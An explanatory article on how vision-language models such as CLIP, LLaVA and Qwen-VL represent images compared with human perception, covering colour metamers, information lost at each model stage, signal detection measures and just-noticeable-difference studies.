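# Comparing how vision-language models represent images with human visual perception

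## What it means for two images to be the same to an observer

A vision-language model (VLM) is an artificial neural network that relates images to text. Some VLMs score how well a caption fits a photograph, and others answer typed questions about the photograph. People can do both, and researchers in machine learning, neuroscience and psychology compare which differences between images models and people detect, and whether they miss the same ones. Part of the interest comes from neuroscience. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues note in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* that deep networks have become the leading models of human vision and hearing, so a mismatch between a network and a person counts against a theory of the brain as well as against the network.

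A typical VLM that answers in words has four parts that run in sequence. Image preprocessing resizes the picture, often crops it, and rescales its pixel values. The vision encoder, itself a neural network, turns the pixels into vectors (lists of numbers), usually one for each small square patch of the picture. The connector converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then produces an answer from the converted vectors and the typed question.

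CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, also has preprocessing and a vision encoder, but it has a text encoder instead of a connector and a language model. Each encoder produces one vector, and the model outputs a score for how closely the image's vector and the caption's vector point in the same direction. Models like this are called "contrastive" because training pulls the vectors of an image and its own caption together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. Models that answer in words often contain a vision encoder from CLIP or a close relative. Experimenters can ask them the same questions they ask people, whereas CLIP gives only vectors and scores.

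A person and a VLM both sort images into sets whose members they cannot tell apart. A researcher can compare these sets directly, because the images in them are the same objects for the person and the model. By contrast, there is no known way to match the model's activations to the person's percept. Given a photograph of a dog, the VLM's encoder may output hundreds of thousands of numbers. The person can say "a dog" or press a button, but nobody can read a matching list of numbers out of what the person sees.

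### Matching lights with three knobs

Colour science has worked this way since the nineteenth century. In the standard experiment, an observer looks at a small disc split into two halves. A test light fills one half, and a mixture of three fixed lights, called primaries, fills the other. The observer adjusts the intensities of the primaries until the halves look identical. Brainard and Stockman, in *Colorimetry*, illustrate the method with measurements that used primaries at 645 nm (red), 526 nm (green) and 444 nm (blue).

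With some provisos, a person with normal colour vision can match any test light in this way. No mixture of two primaries may match the third. When the test light has a single wavelength, the observer usually has to move one primary to the test side to complete the match, and experimenters record this as a negative amount of that primary. The data for each light consist only of the three knob settings, not how the halves look. Smith and Pokorny (2003), in *Color Matching and Color Discrimination*, call the appearance at the match irrelevant and mostly avoid colour names for lights.

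A test light and a mixture of primaries can look the same to an observer and still differ physically. A full physical description gives a light's power at every wavelength, and the mixture may have its power at quite different wavelengths from the test light. Physically different lights that an observer cannot tell apart are called metamers, and the term now also covers other stimuli, including images.

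A light can have any amount of power at any number of wavelengths, yet people can match its colour by adjusting just three lights. As Lee recounts in a history of ideas about colour, Mayer and other early physicists who described three-colour matching often explained it by assuming that the spectrum had only three types of ray. Thomas Young saw that the spectrum could be continuous if the eye had just three types of receptor.

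These receptors are the cones, which serve daytime vision and come in three types, most sensitive to long, middle and short wavelengths. A photon's wavelength affects the chance that a cone absorbs it, but not how the cone responds once it has. So a single cone type cannot distinguish a dim light near its peak sensitivity from a brighter light at a wavelength further from that peak. The two halves of the disc match when each cone type absorbs photons at the same rate from both halves. This gives three equations, which the observer can satisfy by adjusting three intensities.

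The matches alone show only that colour vision passes through three independent signals somewhere between the light and the observer's response. Other evidence places this limit at the cones. Matches still hold when the surround is coloured or the observer has just looked at a moderately bright coloured field, even when this changes how both halves look. This is expected if the halves already have the same effect on the receptors. People who lack one cone type need only two primaries, according to lecture slides from NYU. They also accept the matches that people with all three types make, and Brainard and Stockman add that gene sequencing can now confirm which cone pigments a person has.

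### A two-receptor eye, worked through

The arithmetic is easier for an eye with two receptors in a world with three wavelengths. A light is written as its power at the short, middle and long wavelengths, in that order. Receptor A has sensitivities (1, 0.5, 0) and receptor B has (0, 0.5, 1). A receptor's response is the light's power times the receptor's sensitivity at each wavelength, added up over all three.

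The light (1, 2, 1) gives A a response of 1×1 + 0.5×2 + 0×1 = 2 and B a response of 0×1 + 0.5×2 + 1×1 = 2. The light (2, 0, 2) has no middle wavelength, but A still responds with 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 and B with 0 + 0 + 2 = 2. Both lights produce the responses (2, 2), so they are metamers for this eye.

Subtracting the first light from the second gives (1, −2, 1). This difference changes A by 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 and B by 0 − 1 + 1 = 0, so any multiple of it can be added to a light without the eye detecting the change, as long as no wavelength ends up with negative power. Adding half of it to (1, 2, 1) gives (1.5, 1, 1.5), and subtracting all of it gives (0, 4, 0), a pure middle-wavelength light. All of these lights produce (2, 2), so the light can't be determined from (2, 2) alone.

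The real case has the same form with more numbers. Colour scientists often sample the spectrum every 10 nanometres from 400 to 700, so a light becomes a list b of 31 numbers. The cone sensitivities fill a table R with 3 rows and 31 columns, and the cone responses are r = Rb. Three independent equations in 31 unknowns leave 31 − 3 = 28 independent directions of change that the eye cannot register. Sampling every nanometre would leave 298, because there are still only three cone responses. Changes along these directions are called "metameric blacks" because they have the same effect on the cones as no light. None of them can exist as a light by itself, because the difference between two metamers always has negative energy somewhere in the spectrum, as (1, −2, 1) does (Wandell, 2015, lecture slides). A computer can find all 28 directions, and Brainard and Stockman describe how to make any number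 of metamers of a light by adding random combinations of them.

This depends on matches behaving linearly. If light W matches X and Y matches Z, then W and Y together must match X and Z together, and two matching lights must still match when both become brighter by the same factor. These are two of Grassmann's laws, published in 1853, and they hold well in tests.

Suppose we rewire the small eye to output the sum and difference of its receptors, A + B and A − B. The lights (1, 2, 1) and (2, 0, 2) now both give (4, 0) instead of (2, 2), so they are still metamers. Wandell states the general result that any invertible linear transformation of the three matching curves predicts the same metamers. Two systems can therefore output completely different numbers and still have exactly the same metamers. This also means that we cannot tell from matching experiments which set of numbers the visual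 system "really" uses, and Brainard and Stockman call it conservative to say nothing about colour vision that depends on the choice.

### From lights to images

The same vocabulary applies to images. A representation is the set of activations that an image produces at a specified stage of a system, such as the output of a VLM's vision encoder. The forward map, f, takes an image x to its representation f(x). For the small eye, f multiplies a light by A's and B's sensitivities. The preimage of a representation is the set of all images that f maps to it. For the response (2, 2), the preimage is the family of lights from (0, 4, 0) to (2, 0, 2). An invariance is a change to an image that does not change its representation, such as adding (1, −2, 1) to a light in the small-eye example.

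Whether two images are the same to an observer depends on the stage of processing at which they are compared. Feather and colleagues point out that in a feedforward network, where information moves only from earlier stages to later ones, no later stage can recover a difference between two inputs once they share a representation. Preimages, the sets of inputs that share a representation, can therefore grow from stage to stage but never shrink. If two photographs leave a VLM's encoder with identical vectors, the language model that receives them cannot tell the photographs apart, however capable it is.

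The small eye's table of sensitivities makes (1, −2, 1) invisible whatever light it is added to. In a neural network encoder, however, a change that has no effect on one photograph may have a large effect on another, so an invariance found for particular images can't be assumed to hold for others without further evidence.

Nobody can write down f for a person beyond the first few steps, so "same" has to be defined by behaviour. Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon (2013), in *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods*, argue that calling two sensations the same is meaningless without an established method for showing that they are not different. On their account, to show that two lights are metamers, an experimenter has to test whether the observer can tell them apart and find performance no better than chance. Having the observer adjust the lights until they match is a shortcut, which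 they accept only because the discrimination test can confirm the result.

Even a clear verdict of "same" shows only that the difference between two stimuli was lost somewhere between the light and the observer's report, not where. Morgan and colleagues start from the physiologist Brindley's principle that if two stimuli send physically indistinguishable signals from the sense organs to the brain, the sensations a person reports must be indistinguishable too. The reverse does not follow. Someone who has lost colour vision through brain damage may find two lights identical even though their cones respond quite differently to each. With an open model, a researcher can look at each stage to find where the difference was lost.

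Whether two images count as the same also depends on the task. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) extends the idea to whole scenes. A person views one scene, later sees a generated version of it, and says whether the two are the same. The paper treats a "same" response as a sign that the two internal representations align, and so as evidence of what the brain encoded and retained. This is a much looser standard than a colour match. A person who saw both scenes side by side could probably find differences, and the test must partly measure forgetting.

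The "standard observer" of colour science is an average over people whose colour vision differs. The pigments in the lens, the centre of the retina and the cones vary from person to person, so two colours that are metamers for one person can look slightly different to another.

Knowing that two images look the same to an observer does not tell us what they look like. The textbook chapter *Color* explains that color matching predicts when two lights will look the same but cannot tell us what they look like. A model could in principle have exactly the same metamers as a person, and we still would not know whether anything in it resembles seeing red.

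### Two ways to differ from people

A model can merge images that people distinguish, or separate images that people merge. Even a very simple system can do both. One example, compared with the two-receptor eye, is a camera with one sensor for the short wavelength, (1, 0, 0), and one for the long, (0, 0, 1).

| Light (short, middle, long) | Eye's response | Camera's response |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
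| (2, 0, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| (1, 0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The lights (1, 2, 1) and (2, 0, 2) look the same to the eye but produce different responses in the camera, while (1, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 1) produce the same responses in the camera but look different to the eye. Each device has two sensors, so neither takes in more than the other, but they differ in which changes in light they can't detect. No later processing can correct the camera's output for every light. Brainard and Stockman cite Horn's proof that when no exact linear transformation turns one device's sensitivities into the other's, there is always a pair of lights that produce identical responses in the first device and different responses in the second.

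Neural networks show both mismatches. Feather and colleagues studied several networks, including CLIP encoders, and synthesised images that produce nearly the same activations at a late stage of a network as a natural photograph does. People often could not recognise what these images were meant to show, so the network was treating images as alike that people see as different. For the opposite mismatch, they cite earlier findings that noise or a small shift of the picture can disrupt a model's judgement but not a person's, and that attackers can alter a model's decision with changes too small for people to see.

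Merging and separating have to be tested separately. To test for merging, a researcher finds images for which the model gives the same output and shows them to people. To test for separating, the researcher starts with images that people cannot tell apart and feeds them to the model. A useless model can pass either test alone. A model that gives the same output for every image passes the test for separating, because it never separates images that people merge, while one that copies every pixel passes the test for merging, because it never merges any images.

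The pixel-copier also raises the question of how much separation should count against a model. A real encoder's activations will usually differ at some decimal place after almost any edit, even one that nobody can see, so a researcher has to decide how close two sets of activations must be to count as the same. According to *Methodological foundations for locating the neural correlates of low-level visual experience*, a neural system cannot be the basis of visual experience if it represents colours across the visual field in finer or coarser detail than that experience does. This standard seems too strict for a VLM. Extra detail in the encoder is a difference from human vision, but it may be harmless unless it changes a score or an answer. By contrast, the language model can only guess at detail that the encoder has merged away.

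## What each stage of a vision-language model keeps of an image

A VLM produces a new representation of an image at every stage, so "the model's representation" is ambiguous unless a researcher names the stage. Two photographs can have different representations at one stage and identical ones at the next. LLaVA, an open VLM that researchers often study, has simple parts, which makes it easy to follow what information each stage loses.

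LLaVA 1.5 shrinks a photograph of 3,000 by 2,000 pixels to fit into a square of 336 by 336 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, this reduces 18 million numbers to 338,688, or about 2%. Shrinking replaces each group of neighbouring pixels with roughly their average, so four grey pixels with the value 100 and a tiny checkerboard of 80s and 120s both become the same grey pixel. A person looking closely at the full-size photograph may see the checkerboard, but no later part of the model can respond to it. Because this step is linear, like the two-receptor eye, adding the same checkerboard pattern to any other such group of pixels makes no difference either.

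Many newer models lose less at this point. Some cut a large image into tiles and encode each tile separately, and others accept images at close to their original size. But more detail does not always lead to better answers. *SemVink* (2025) tested VLMs on pictures with hidden content that people can find by zooming out. The models missed the hidden content at high resolution but found it in shrunken copies. Shrinking a picture can't add information, so the large version must already have had what the models needed.

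LLaVA's vision encoder, which comes from CLIP, divides the square into 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. The encoder's first step turns the 588 numbers in each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers, so there is room to keep everything. The later layers mix information between patches, and any of them can lose some of it. CLIP was trained to match images to captions, which does little to make it keep details that captions rarely mention. The connector then turns each vector of 1,024 numbers into one of 4,096, the size the language model uses for words. Finally, the language model processes these vectors together with the question and outputs a probability for each possible next word. Very different photographs of dogs can lead to the same answer, as they can for a person.

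### When a match at one stage carries forward

If two images have the same representation at one stage of a feedforward network, they have the same representation at every later stage. This also holds for a VLM if both images come with the same text question and the model generates text without random sampling.

Two images with the same representation at one stage may still differ at later stages if those stages receive anything the representation leaves out. Qwen3-VL, for instance, feeds vectors from several encoder layers into its language model, so two images that match only at the encoder's last layer may still get different answers. The match also has to be exact, because later layers can enlarge a small difference. A researcher who has matched two images only approximately needs to check how much they differ in later layers.

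It is easy to make this mistake with CLIP's pooled embedding, the single vector that CLIP compares with captions. In the CLIP model that LLaVA uses, this vector has 768 numbers. LLaVA takes as input the 576 patch vectors from the encoder's second-to-last layer, which contain 589,824 numbers in total, rather than the pooled embedding. Two images can therefore have the same pooled embedding, and so the same CLIP score for every caption, but give LLaVA different inputs.

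Pooling loses information. Suppose one image has the patch vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has (0.5, 0.5) twice. Both average to (0.5, 0.5), but a model that reads the patch vectors separately can tell the images apart. CLIP's pooling is more complicated than an average, but it too reduces many vectors to one.

### How much the connector loses

*Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studied three connectors. LLaVA's is a two-layer network that converts each patch vector separately. Idefics2's is a "perceiver resampler", which condenses all the patch vectors into a fixed set of 64. Qwen2.5-VL's merges every four neighbouring patch vectors into one. LLaVA's connector outputs four times as many numbers as it receives, so it need not lose any information. Qwen2.5-VL's outputs about 70% as many as it receives, and Idefics2's about 40%.

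Li and colleagues' first measure is the overlap of nearest neighbours. For each image, they found the k images with the closest encoder vectors, did the same with the connector's output, and calculated the share of neighbours that appeared in both lists. They used images from the question-answering datasets SEED-Bench, VQAv2 and VizWiz, the last of which contains photographs from blind and partially sighted people. LLaVA and Idefics2 kept roughly half of the neighbours, with LLaVA reaching the highest overlap, 61.6%, at k = 100. Qwen2.5-VL kept only about 10%. They averaged each image's patch vectors before comparing images, so this measure has the same limitation as the pooling example.

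Nearest neighbours can change without any loss of information. Among the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), the nearest neighbour of (0, 0) is (0, 0.5). Multiplying the second coordinate by ten moves (0, 0.5) to (0, 5), so (1, 0) becomes the nearest. No information is lost, because dividing by ten restores the original points. The rewired two-receptor eye kept its metamers for the same reason.

Li and colleagues tested whether the reshuffling did harm by searching a set of bird photographs covering 200 species for the images most similar to each photograph. The table shows the share of searches that found the right species among the top five results. It also shows the reconstruction error, the second measure, on photographs from the COCO dataset.

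| Model | Vectors before connector | Vectors after connector | Neighbours kept (birds) | Right species in top five, before and after | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 576 of 1,024 numbers | 576 of 4,096 numbers | 40% | 21.8%, 17.2% | 0.087 |
| Idefics2 | 576 of 1,152 numbers | 64 of 4,096 numbers | 39% | 30.8%, 25.3% | 0.796 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 576 of 1,280 numbers | 144 of 3,584 numbers | 8% | 11.7%, 26.4% | 1.069 |

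LLaVA's result fell by about 21% on these figures, although the paper's text reports a fall of 41.4%. Qwen2.5-VL kept the fewest neighbours, but its result improved. The size of that improvement depends heavily on the similarity measure. When Li and colleagues compared vectors by inner product instead of straight-line distance, Qwen2.5-VL rose only from 24.2% before the connector to 26.7% after it.

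For the reconstruction measure, they trained a separate network for each model to recover the encoder's patch vectors from the connector's output. The error is the squared difference between the original and recovered vectors, and a large error on a patch suggests that the connector lost information there. Comparisons between models are unreliable. Qwen2.5-VL's average error was 1.069 on all five datasets they tried. They had rescaled the vectors by their mean and standard deviation, so a network that ignored its input and always output the average vector would probably score about 1. Qwen2.5-VL's error therefore seems to reflect a reconstruction network that failed to learn more than any loss in the connector. The error also depends on the type of reconstruction network. On VizWiz, LLaVA's error was 0.050 with a small network and 0.237 with a transformer, the type they used for the other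 two models. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the connector's losses from the limits of the reconstruction network.

Comparisons within one model are fairer, because the same network reconstructs every image. For LLaVA and Idefics2, images with higher reconstruction error tended to get worse captions. On a standard measure of agreement with human captions, LLaVA scored 74.0 on the quarter of COCO images with the highest error and 87.0 on the quarter with the lowest. Idefics2 scored 40.8 and 66.1, respectively.

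VizWiz also marks which part of each photograph contains the answer. LLaVA was less accurate when the error was high in the patches covering that part, but not when it was high elsewhere. In one case, a user asked for the fifth number in a photograph and LLaVA answered "18". The correct digit was an 8, and patches covering it were among the ten with the highest error. For Idefics2, high error anywhere in the photograph was associated with wrong answers, and Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear relationship. The correlations between error and caption quality were weak, between −0.08 and −0.23, and cluttered photographs may simply be harder both to reconstruct and to describe. So the connector probably causes some wrong answers, but we can't determine how many from these results.

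### When answers fall short of the encoder

A VLM can also give a wrong answer even when its encoder has kept the relevant detail. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared VLMs' answers with a direct readout of their encoders. In one task, the first image has a dot on it, the second has four lettered dots, and the model must pick the letter that marks the corresponding point. The direct readout takes the encoder's vector at the reference dot and chooses the lettered dot with the most similar vector. Of the six tasks, only depth estimation required any training for the readout. In the main VLMs, only the connector was trained, while the encoder and the language model stayed unchanged, so if a VLM did worse than the readout, the problem had to arise after the encoder. The results for the VLM with a CLIP encoder were as follows.

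| Task | Readout of encoder | VLM's answers | VLM's answers, blank image | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in two views of a scene | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% | 25% |
| Same part on two similar objects | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% | 25% |
| Parts with the same function | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% | 25% |
| Which object is closer | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% | 50% |
| Which painting has the same style | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% | 50% |
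| Odd object out | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% | 25–33% |

On most tasks the VLM did about as well with a blank image as with the real one. With DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images, the gap between the readout and the VLM's answers on the first task was even larger (81.9% versus 17.0%). When Fu and colleagues applied their readout to the image vectors inside the connector and the language model, accuracy mostly did not fall until the final layer. Training the language model on a task usually helped more than training the connector or the encoder, which again suggests that the problem was in using the information.

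The readout gets the positions of the dots from the researcher, whereas the VLM has to find the dots and letters itself. This difference matters in *VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer models on abstract squiggles. Qwen3-VL-2B matched 29.0% of them correctly, while a comparison of its internal vectors at the marked positions matched 74.2%. With familiar shapes such as stars, the same model reached 97.3% when it could reason in words first. The paper concludes that VLMs struggle to compare things they have no names for.

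Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, disputes this. The matching squiggles were exact copies, so comparing vectors at the marked positions mainly tests whether the pixels are identical. Zhang instead trained a probe, a small classifier, on the vector at the position where the language model produces its answer. On a similar squiggle task, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41% correctly, the probe got 64%, and the comparison at marked positions got 100%. The fairer gap, between the model and the probe, is therefore 23 points instead of 59, and it was nearly the same for shapes with names. Removing or amplifying the signal the probe used changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so the model was not using that information to answer.

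Matching parts of different real objects failed in another way. Zhang's probe at the answer position did no better than the model's own answers, but a readout from the image vectors did about 16 points better than the probe. The information was inside the language model but did not reach the answer position. Zhang then trained only the attention components that compare the two images, about 0.02% of the model's parameters, and accuracy rose by 25 to 28 points across the two models tested. This is better evidence than a probe alone that the information was available, because the VLM itself used it with the encoder unchanged.

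Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how common such failures are. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in over 6,000 images, and used a probe to check whether the image vectors inside the language model supported the right answer. By this estimate, the vectors supported the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

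Because probes make mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound on the share of errors in which the model fails to use evidence it has. They made the relevant object harder to see, for example by blurring it, and measured how often the probe then found nothing. They assumed that the probe would find nothing at least that often when the evidence really is missing. Suppose the probe finds nothing in 20% of errors with the original images and in 80% after blurring. Evidence can then be missing in at most 20/80, or 25%, of errors, so at least 75% must be failures to use it. The actual lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen, and they cover only simple questions about one object.

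Encoders appear to do less well on harder questions. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) probed 14 encoders, ten of them from the VLMs under test. The probes recovered counts and local structure well, but on two of the tasks they rarely recovered the complete answer. These failures don't prove that the information is absent, since a better probe might find it. But some VLM errors may occur because the encoder lost information, not because the language model failed to use it.

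The same split appears in tests of whether a model registers a change to an image. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined 83 cases in which altering the image had little effect on Qwen3-VL's answers. Probes on the encoders of six VLMs could still separate altered from original images with 72% to 79% accuracy. Guessing would give 50% if altered and original images were equally common, so the encoders registered many of the changes but perhaps not all.

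A mismatch between a VLM's answers and a person's therefore does not by itself show that they represent the image differently. In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), VLMs often misjudged whether two circles overlapped when the gap between them was small. Probes trained on the encoder and connector outputs of two open models indicated that the language model had the information it needed. Someone who saw only the answers might have concluded that the encoder does not distinguish touching circles from separate ones.

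A VLM's answer of "different" is more informative about what each stage keeps than an answer of "same". If the VLM reliably reports a difference between two images, and only when there is one, the difference must have survived every stage. If it calls them the same when they differ, resizing may have removed the difference, or the language model may have received it but not used it.

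## Same-or-different tests and the smallest visible change

People also sometimes answer "same" when they have noticed a faint difference, perhaps because they are unsure of it. Experimental psychologists therefore use tasks and statistics that separate what an observer can detect from how readily the observer reports it. Researchers now apply modified versions of these methods to VLMs.

### Three ways to ask

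In a same-different task, the observer sees two images and says whether they are the same. Some pairs should be identical, since otherwise an observer could score perfectly by always answering "different". A VLM receives both images with a typed question, which must specify what "same" means. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) used questions about whether two images shared one property, such as the length of a line. Marsili, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Same or Not?*, collected 561,000 questions about whether two similar images show the same object. Two photographs of a mug from different sides would count as the same there, even though they look different. To test for metamers, the question has to be whether the two images look different in any way.

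In a two-alternative forced choice, the observer has to pick one of two images, for example the one with more contrast. The observer can't answer "no difference", so even someone reluctant to report differences has to use faint evidence. Observers may still favour the first or the second image, so experimenters swap the order to cancel this out.

The third task is adjustment, as in the colour-matching experiment with three knobs. A VLM can't turn a knob, so researchers instead show it a series of images and look for where its answer changes, or search for the image whose encoder vector is closest to a target. Adjustment is quick, but each person decides what counts as a match. Some studies ask people only to name what an image shows, which is a much looser test of sameness.

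As the difference between two images grows, an observer answers correctly more often. The psychometric function is the curve that describes this rise. Suppose one photograph is brighter than another by 1%, 2%, 4% or 8%, and an observer picks the brighter one in 52%, 60%, 75% and 95% of trials, respectively. Guessing would give 50%, so 75% is halfway between guessing and a perfect score. The just noticeable difference (JND) at this success rate is a 4% change in brightness.

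*Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) applied this definition to a vision model that compared charts showing correlations of different strengths. It fitted the same type of curve to the model's choices and to people's, and the thresholds agreed closely. A psychometric function can also reveal a bias towards one answer. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) fitted curves to judgements of images that could be seen as a duck or a rabbit. The curve's midpoint measures the bias towards one animal, and its slope measures sensitivity.

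### Separating sensitivity from bias

In a same-different task, a hit is an answer of "different" to a pair that differs, and a false alarm is an answer of "different" to an identical pair. The measure d′ (d-prime) combines the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 0.50, about 0.5 for 0.69 and about −0.5 for 0.31. An observer with a hit rate of 0.69 and a false-alarm rate of 0.31 therefore has a d′ of about 1. The table compares this observer with two others.

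| Observer | "Different" when the pair differs | "Different" when it is identical | Correct on balanced trials | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 69% | 31% | 69% | 1.0 |
| Cautious | 31% | 7% | 62% | 1.0 |
| Eager | 93% | 69% | 62% | 1.0 |

All three are equally good at telling the two kinds of pair apart. Signal detection theory explains this by assuming that each pair produces evidence of a difference, in an amount that varies from trial to trial. The evidence follows one bell curve for identical pairs and another of the same width for different pairs, with their centres d′ standard deviations apart. The observer answers "different" whenever the evidence exceeds a fixed level, called the criterion.

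If c is the criterion's distance from the midpoint between the curves, the hit rate is Φ(d′/2 − c) and the false-alarm rate is Φ(−d′/2 − c), where Φ is the inverse of z. With d′ = 1 and c = 1, the hit rate is Φ(−0.5) = 31% and the false-alarm rate is Φ(−1.5) = 7%, which are the cautious observer's rates. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same formulas for memory tests.

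A model that answers "same" to every pair scores 50% on a test with 50 identical pairs and 50 different ones, the score expected from guessing. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 0, and z(0) is minus infinity, so researchers usually add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total number of trials. Both rates become 0.5/51, or about 1%, and d′ is 0.

But this zero reflects only the model's answers. Its internal evidence may still differ between identical and different pairs without ever reaching the criterion for answering "different". Suppose the model gives the word "different" a probability of 2% for every identical pair and 6% for every different pair. If it outputs the more probable word, it will always answer "same", but a researcher who sets the cut-off at 4% can sort every pair correctly.

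Such probabilities are often summarized by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen different pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen identical one. An AUC of 50% means the scores carry no information. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) used answer probabilities in this way for language models. *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?* (2026) did a similar check on VLMs, which had to report whether a position in a grid matched the one from a few steps earlier. The models missed many matches and made few false alarms, which suggested a strict criterion for reporting a match. But when the comparison went back two or three steps, the AUC also fell towards chance, so a different criterion would not have helped much.

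The criterion can also change with the question. *Represented but misread* (2026), which studied judgements about text, concludes that the criterion depends on both the model and the prompt. Researchers therefore can't assume that the bias they measure in a model with one question will be the same with another.

Bias towards one answer can even reverse the ranking of two models. Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, asked 18 open VLMs whether two wildlife photographs showed the same individual animal. On randomly chosen pairs, InternVL3.5-30B was right more often than Qwen2.5-VL-3B (61.2% against 55.9%), but Qwen had the higher average d′ (0.66 against 0.57). Across the tests, 17 of the 18 models leaned towards answering "same".

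Rayeed and colleagues also built a harder set in which photographs of different animals looked very similar and photographs of the same animal looked different. On this set, 17 models had a negative d′, meaning that they answered "same" more often for different animals than for the same one. A model whose answers did not depend on the images would score around zero. These models seem to have judged by overall resemblance, which was misleading here.

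Without identical pairs, researchers can't calculate a false-alarm rate. *VDiff-Bench* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026) tested 11 VLMs with 1,756 questions about 1,543 pairs of images, none of them identical. The model had to choose the true difference from four options, one of which was "no difference". On changes to noise, texture, overall colour and lighting, three small open models scored between 8.7% and 33.3%, where random guessing gives 25%. They chose "no difference" on 51% to 81% of these questions. Grok 4.3, a much larger model, scored 5.3% on noise. These scores could come from poor detection, a strong preference for "no difference", or both.

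High scores are easier to interpret because a model has to pick the right difference to earn them, and can't just always report some difference. Kimi K2.5 scored 88.8% on the same group of changes, so it must have registered most of them.

### Why finding no difference does not prove equality

Two stimuli are metamers only if an observer does no better than chance at telling them apart. Suppose an observer gets 50 out of 100 balanced trials right. The 95% confidence interval for the observer's true success rate runs from about 40% to 60%. A rate of 60% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5 for an unbiased observer, so the result is compatible with a weak ability to see the difference.

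Small tests make accuracy estimates even less certain. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* used 20 same-different trials for each contrast condition in one of its tasks. If a model answers 10 of the 20 correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is roughly 30% to 70%.

To claim that two images are the same to an observer, a researcher has to choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference in performance that would be too small to matter. If the margin is 5 percentage points either side of chance, the whole confidence interval has to fit between 45% and 55%. With 100 trials the interval is too wide whatever the score, and with 400 it barely fits, and only if the score is very close to 50%. The researcher has to set the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards it is always possible to choose one wide enough to support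 the claim.

A VLM that generates text without random sampling gives the same answer each time it receives the same image pair and question, so 400 repetitions count as one observation. With random sampling, repetitions show how much the answer varies for that pair, but they don't show how the model would answer for other pairs.

### Just noticeable differences in model answers

*Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) measured the smallest change that each of 20 VLMs reported. Its dataset has 489,065 altered images made from 21,598 originals. The alterations include blur, noise, JPEG compression, changes in brightness, colour and contrast, added masks and watermarks, and camera movements in a simulated scene. Most come in 50 or 100 steps of increasing strength.

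Chen and colleagues showed the model each original with increasingly strong alterations of it, one at a time, and asked whether there was a noticeable difference. The threshold was the first step at which the model answered "yes", provided that it also did so at the next two steps. The model had to explain each answer, and a separate language model discarded any "yes" that the explanation contradicted. The team then averaged the thresholds over all the originals.

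Twelve people did a different task, in which each moved a slider to find the lowest step at which the image seemed to flicker. The table shows the average thresholds for the people and three of the models. A lower threshold means the observer noticed the change at an earlier step.

| Change (number of steps) | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur (50) | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.27 | 2.87 |
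| Brightness (50) | 8.91 | 20.26 | 19.66 | 32.56 |
| Colour saturation (50) | 4.18 | 9.69 | 8.93 | 25.46 |
| Contrast (50) | 3.42 | 14.96 | 15.57 | 29.42 |
| JPEG compression (100) | 52.68 | 41.28 | 44.38 | 97.19 |
| Noise (50) | 2.24 | 7.76 | 8.69 | 12.83 |
| Text watermark (50) | 1.73 | 25.15 | 20.37 | 29.63 |
| Camera angle (50) | 1.13 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 5.50 |

People noticed most changes earlier than any model, and the gap was widest for faint text watermarks. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to people on blur and camera angle. Both of them and two of the InternVL2.5 models reported a difference earlier than people did on JPEG compression.

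Part of the gap may come from differences between the tasks. Flicker makes small differences easy to spot, and the models' version has no equivalent. The procedure also never presents two identical images, so a model that answered "yes" every time, with a suitable explanation, would get a threshold of 1 and beat people in every row of the table. This makes the JPEG result hard to interpret.

Invalid answers can inflate thresholds. For several smaller models, including LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Chen and colleagues classed more than 80% of the answers as invalid, mostly because content was missing. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's blur threshold of 47.69 therefore probably reflects the form of its answers more than its ability to detect blur.

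Thresholds also depended on the question's wording. In tests on four models, naming the type of change lowered the blur threshold by 38% on average and the threshold for banding (visible steps in what should be a smooth gradient) by 68%. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave conflicting results within the same paper. In a pilot with 50 photographs, it reported a contrast difference about 75% of the time even in the mildest range, steps 0 to 5, but in the main test its average contrast threshold was 36.39 out of 50.

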